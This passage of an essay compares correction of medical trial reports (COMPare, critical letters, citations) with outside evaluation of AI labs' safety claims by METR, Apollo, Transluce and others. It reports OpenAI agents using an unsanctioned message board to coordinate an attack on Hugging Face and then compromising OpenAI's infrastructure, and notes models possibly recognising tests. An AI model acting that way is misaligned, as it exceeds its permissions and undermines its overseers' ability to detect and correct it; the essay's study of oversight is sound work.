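| The authors' argument | COMPare's answer |
|---|---|
| We fixed our outcomes before anyone saw the results | Researchers should fix them before the trial starts, and the paper must declare later changes |
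| Registries lack space for details of secondary outcomes | Registries don't restrict the listing of secondary outcomes |
| Our unpublished protocol listed the right outcomes | A protocol and a registry entry from the same time should match |
| Measuring the same thing several times gives only one outcome | Each time point counts, because researchers could report only the best one |
| We had no space for two of our three primary outcomes | The paper had space for 16 outcomes that nobody had planned |

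The first argument is the strongest, because researchers who settle their outcomes before seeing any results can't choose the ones that came out well. But readers can credit them for this only if the paper mentions the change and a dated public record supports it.

Other replies misdescribed the authors' own papers or the letters they were answering. One team said it had made clear that pneumonia diagnosed by a doctor wasn't a primary outcome, although its paper called this a "co-primary outcome". Another said it was reassured that COMPare had found its trial correctly reported, although COMPare's letter had listed two missing outcomes and four undeclared additions.

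Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and six of those added caveats or further mistakes. Three teams apologised for the wrong thing, saying they should have updated the registry to match the paper. Only one of the 58 misreported trials received a formal correction of its outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

The team wrote follow-up letters about the mistakes in the replies. *The Lancet* printed two, and the *BMJ* and *Annals* accepted them only as online comments. For most readers of the printed journals, the exchange therefore ended with the authors' reply, whether or not it was accurate.

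Goldacre and colleagues can't tell whether the authors misunderstood the rules or were defending their reputations. They suggest a third possibility, "motivated misunderstandings", in which authors don't know the rules well, don't want to learn them, and expect to get through a single round of criticism without anyone checking their reply. That expectation is likely to be right when a journal prints one letter and one reply and then closes the correspondence.

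The Institute for Replication had a better experience in economics, where critics and authors always ended up agreeing on whether a coding error existed. Its teams exchanged reports with the authors before publication, while COMPare submitted its letters to the journals. The private exchange may have made it easier to concede a mistake, or a coding error may be harder to deny than a breach of a guideline.

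### Why citations are a poor measure of correction

Chen and colleagues found no drop in citations to papers after critical letters about them appeared in general science and physics journals, though later researchers should rely less on a paper if the criticism was deserved. They matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field that was published at about the same time and had been cited about as often when the letter appeared. They then followed both for three years. The only statistically significant difference was in *Physical Review A* to *E*, where the criticised papers were cited slightly more. Studies of comments on economics papers had similar results.

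The matching allows for critics' preference for prominent papers, but it can't show why people went on citing the criticised ones. There are several possible reasons:

- The letter was wrong, or the authors answered it well. Unchanged citations would then be the right result.
- The later researchers used a part of the paper that the letter hadn't criticised, such as its method.
- They cited the paper as an example of a disputed finding.
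- They had never heard of the letter.

Chen and colleagues think the last reason is the most likely. Only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised article in a general journal also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for articles in physics journals. The authors' replies were even less visible than the letters. Some researchers also copy references without reading the work. Chen and colleagues mention a critical article that other papers often cited as support for the study it attacked.

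Citations are an especially poor measure in medicine because doctors can change a treatment without writing a paper. Wiebe and colleagues describe a more direct approach by Richard Horton, then editor of *The Lancet*. He checked whether points from letters about three high blood pressure trials appeared in later treatment guidelines. For a claim about an AI model, the equivalent would be to check whether the lab's next safety report or a regulator's guidance reflected the criticism.

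### Deadlines, length, links and a judge

*The Lancet* gave critics two weeks to write and then took an average of five months to publish COMPare's letters, so readers lacked the criticism when they were most likely to be reading the paper. A short deadline for critics also excludes anyone who needs to obtain data or rerun an analysis, and leaves almost no time to send the authors a draft. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* defended a four-week limit as encouraging timely letters, but in *Editors' Reply* (Barbour, Cohen and Yamey, 2005) they agreed to accept later ones. Setting a deadline for the journal to publish letters would do more to make criticism timely. BMJ Group's *Terms & conditions for rapid responses* sets a target of 24 hours for posting approved comments on papers in the *BMJ*.

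Some limit on length is easier to defend. Barbour and colleagues kept theirs at 750 words because longer letters tend to stray from the subject. Editors now have another reason for a limit, since *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* (2026) reports that people are using AI to flood medical journals with letters on an implausible range of specialities. A short letter can still be precise if it links to the full evidence, as COMPare's did, and editors are willing to follow the link. The *BMJ* separates quick comments from the permanent record by allowing responses of up to 600 words online, then editing some down to 300 and publishing them as letters, which appear in the medical database PubMed.

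Criticism also has to be visible from the original paper. Anyone could read the abstracts of the *Annals* trials, but only registered users could read COMPare's comments on them. Half of the critiques in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample were behind a paywall, including seven about papers that were free to read. A separate website doesn't help if few people use it. PubMed Commons, which let researchers comment on papers in the PubMed database, closed in 2018 for that reason.

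A correct, visible comment may change nothing if nobody has to act on it. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* (2025) describes two published studies, one of a children's flu vaccine, where online commenters pointed out that official inspections had raised doubts about the data. Neither journal corrected its study.

At most journals, nobody decides whether a reply has answered the criticism. The large gap between editors' and critics' ratings in the *BMJ* study suggests that neither group should decide alone. Hardwicke and colleagues propose that journals hire an independent editor to handle criticism and publish every decision. Goldacre and colleagues see value in an appeals process outside the journal, but warn that it could be slow or that interest groups could abuse it. Neither idea has been tested well enough to show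 that it would lead to more corrections.

Some rulings would take little work. If a critic says an outcome is missing, the editor can ask the authors for the page where it appears, which takes far less time than the hours COMPare spent on each trial. A judge could settle a dispute about how many transcripts an AI lab's grader had misjudged in the same way, provided the judge could read them. It is harder to decide whether a flaw undermines a paper's conclusion, but the judge could at least say which points the authors had answered and which they had skipped, and attach that ruling to the original paper.

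## Outside evaluators and the labs' published responses

AI labs publish most of their safety claims on their own websites, so the lab decides whether an outsider reviews a claim, what the reviewer sees and often what the reviewer may publish. In medicine, by contrast, the journal decides whether to print a criticism of a paper. Since 2025 Anthropic has given reviewer access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR sells no competing model, so it doesn't have the conflict of interest that OpenAI and Anthropic had when they tested each other's models. But it needs the lab's consent to see anything that isn't public.

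### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. METR (2025) had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. The table shows how METR's verdicts changed over the following year.

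| Anthropic's claim | METR's review | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | October 2025 | Agreed |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | March 2026 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| The risk that models up to Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research is very low | May 2026 | The report didn't adequately support this |
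| The same kind of risk from the models of July 2026 is low | November 2026 | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

The main disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer didn't intend. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable for a review to use that evidence, but developers can't use it to decide whether to release a model because it only becomes available after release.

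METR was harsher in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report. It found that Anthropic hadn't made its case, not that the risk was high.

Anthropic prepared changes to its reports in response to both spring reviews. It gave METR a revised Opus 4.6 report on 3 March, and METR published separate reviews of the old and new versions. METR did the same in May. Both times it told readers to rely on the original review, because it assessed the report as METR first received it. If METR had reviewed only the corrected text, readers might have thought Anthropic got everything right the first time. Each pair of reviews has an appendix on how the two differ, which helps readers trace the criticisms Anthropic addressed. This is better evidence that outside review corrects a lab's claims than anything from the 2025 tests between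 rivals, although nobody has counted the errors removed.

A review of one section of a report is not evidence about the others. METR reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 report. The report also disclosed a serious lapse in the company's protection against biological weapons, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't.

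### A verdict without most of its evidence

In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses the threshold when its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from extra computing power.

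METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" gave readers a firmer answer than Anthropic had.

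METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk was low but disputed the threshold. The review was part of a larger investigation, in which Anthropic shared extensive private data. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

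Anthropic used this right heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and might help rival developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

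Anthropic's reason is credible, since a description of how to speed up AI research could help other companies do the same. But redacting it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. The full evidence wouldn't have settled everything either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

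So outsiders had to form a view from the public part of the report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Several companies, and one incident

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed several companies together. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found no sign that models in training or ordinary use at any participating company had long-term power-seeking goals. METR acknowledged that the methods for detecting such goals might work only on the kinds of misbehaviour they were built around. Monitoring also had predictable gaps, and there was no standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour. The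 result is therefore weaker than a finding that no model had such goals. Still, evaluators conducting an assessment like this can ask each lab the same questions, which a reader comparing the labs' own reports can't do.

METR's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 was much narrower. In July, OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. METR, which took no payment, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and listed what it had not examined: earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and plans to fix the problem. Readers could therefore learn from METR what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI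 was responding adequately.

### The case for working inside a lab

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three general reasons to start sooner and see more:

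- A model can do serious damage while only the lab is using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
- The danger often depends on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. A test of the model can't reveal whether the lab monitors every place it runs, or how staff react to a warning.
- Models may recognise the final tests as tests.

Evaluators therefore want to be "embedded", which means working inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the organisations' own descriptions, some of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

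| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor training and find faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures its monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is preliminarily agreed |
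| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

These assessors will see much more than a customer does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one model used only inside the company, the models' raw written reasoning, many saved transcripts and some internal safety documents. The assessors can use the transcripts to check a grader's decisions. But Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

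### Objections to the access and the money

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports several complaints that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought such conversations mattered because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

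The limits may affect the result as well as the process. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. If so, the honest conclusion would be "we could not tell", which shouldn't reassure readers.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff added to the distrust. By early October it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, allegedly for sharing information with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation, and Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Even a justified dismissal for leaking secrets can make colleagues afraid to answer an evaluator's questions. Written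 rules on what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce that fear. A list of employees approved to speak to evaluators provides some clarity, but it also lets the lab choose whom they can interview.

Money is the more familiar threat to independence. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. An evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to soften its criticism. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

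An evaluator that refuses a lab's money still needs the lab to grant it access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while negotiating the next assessment. Nobody has measured how much the hope of future access softens a report. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data in the autumn after METR's critical review in May, which is mildly encouraging. But that is one evaluator and one lab, and evaluators that lost their access may never have said so publicly.

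### Corrections, secrets and approval

All these arrangements let the lab see a report before the public does. This early access can serve three purposes, and a lab can use the legitimate ones to disguise a veto.

| Purpose | What the lab may properly ask for | How it can become a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | A change to a wrong number, setting or description | The lab calls an unwelcome interpretation an "error", or keeps sending corrections |
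| Protection of secrets and dangerous details | Removal of trade secrets, or of details that would help someone cause harm | The lab classes embarrassing evidence as confidential |
| Approval | Any change, or no publication at all | It is one already |

In 2025 OpenAI combined all three. It wrote that it would "review and approve" assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt it released required written approval before any publication and treated results from unreleased models as confidential. Another exempted non-commercial research on models that were already public. OpenAI pointed to reports by METR, Apollo and others that it had cleared, but that list can't show whether it blocked any others.

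A lab's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 30 of them unfavourable, and labs block 10 of the unfavourable ones. Readers see 90 reports, of which 22% are unfavourable, when the true figure is 30%. If evaluators may announce each blocked report, readers know that 10 are missing and can work out that the true figure is between 20% and 30%.

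The 2026 agreements are better in this respect. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency". Transluce has editorial control and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

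Factual review is the easier purpose to protect, because the rules suggested for forum critics would work here too. Those rules set a fixed deadline, require a public log of corrections, and let the evaluator make the final decision. The evaluator can't make the final decision about secrets, however, because it may not know what would help a competitor or an attacker. Before the work starts, the contract should therefore specify the kinds of information the lab can remove. The lab should give a reason for each redaction, and the report should mark where it occurs. Someone outside the lab's management should also read the unredacted report and be able to overrule the lab's redactions.

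Transluce's agreement comes closest to that last safeguard. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee has real power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, cites court testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. But the group also sees warning signs that the OpenAI nonprofit isn't overseeing the company independently enough. In any case, a committee of OpenAI's own foundation is less neutral than an arbiter both sides have chosen.

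Two of the restrictions go further than redaction. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argues for embedded access on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in such models. The public could therefore miss the findings that most justified the access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents a mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

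*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible if a report would show attackers how to exploit an unfixed weakness, but it needs a fixed end date. Otherwise, a lab could postpone a report by not fixing the problem.

### How often labs respond in public

Labs don't have to act on the findings that outside evaluators publish. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for labs' public responses to such findings. They collected reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

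| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings from tests of an identifiable model or developer, where the labs' own safety frameworks suggest a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

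Using the labs' own frameworks makes it harder for a lab to object that it never promised to address the hazard. Setting the criteria for significant risk in advance also makes it harder for researchers to pick cases that make the labs look bad. Deciding what counts as "proportionate" still takes judgement.

A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The 86% may therefore include findings that labs acted on. A lab might fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or it might not credit the evaluator because it already knew about the problem. If labs had fixed 100 of the 179 problems but publicly linked only 25 of the fixes to a finding, the study would have given the same result.

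The definition also leaves out reasoned rebuttals, which some findings may deserve, because a rebuttal isn't a mitigation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper also co-wrote, warns that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. Because rebuttals don't count, the remaining 14% can't be compared with reply rates in medical journals, where an author can answer a critic without changing anything. The definition could also err in the other direction, since an announced safeguard may not work.

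The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. For most of the serious findings, public documents don't show whether the company acted. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix.

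OpenAI has already used part of such a procedure. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss in 2025, it asked outside reviewers to assess how it had tested whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. That is a fuller reply than most critics of journal articles get, but OpenAI also set the scope of the review. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, explains that it could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and that it didn't evaluate whether releasing the model was a good idea.
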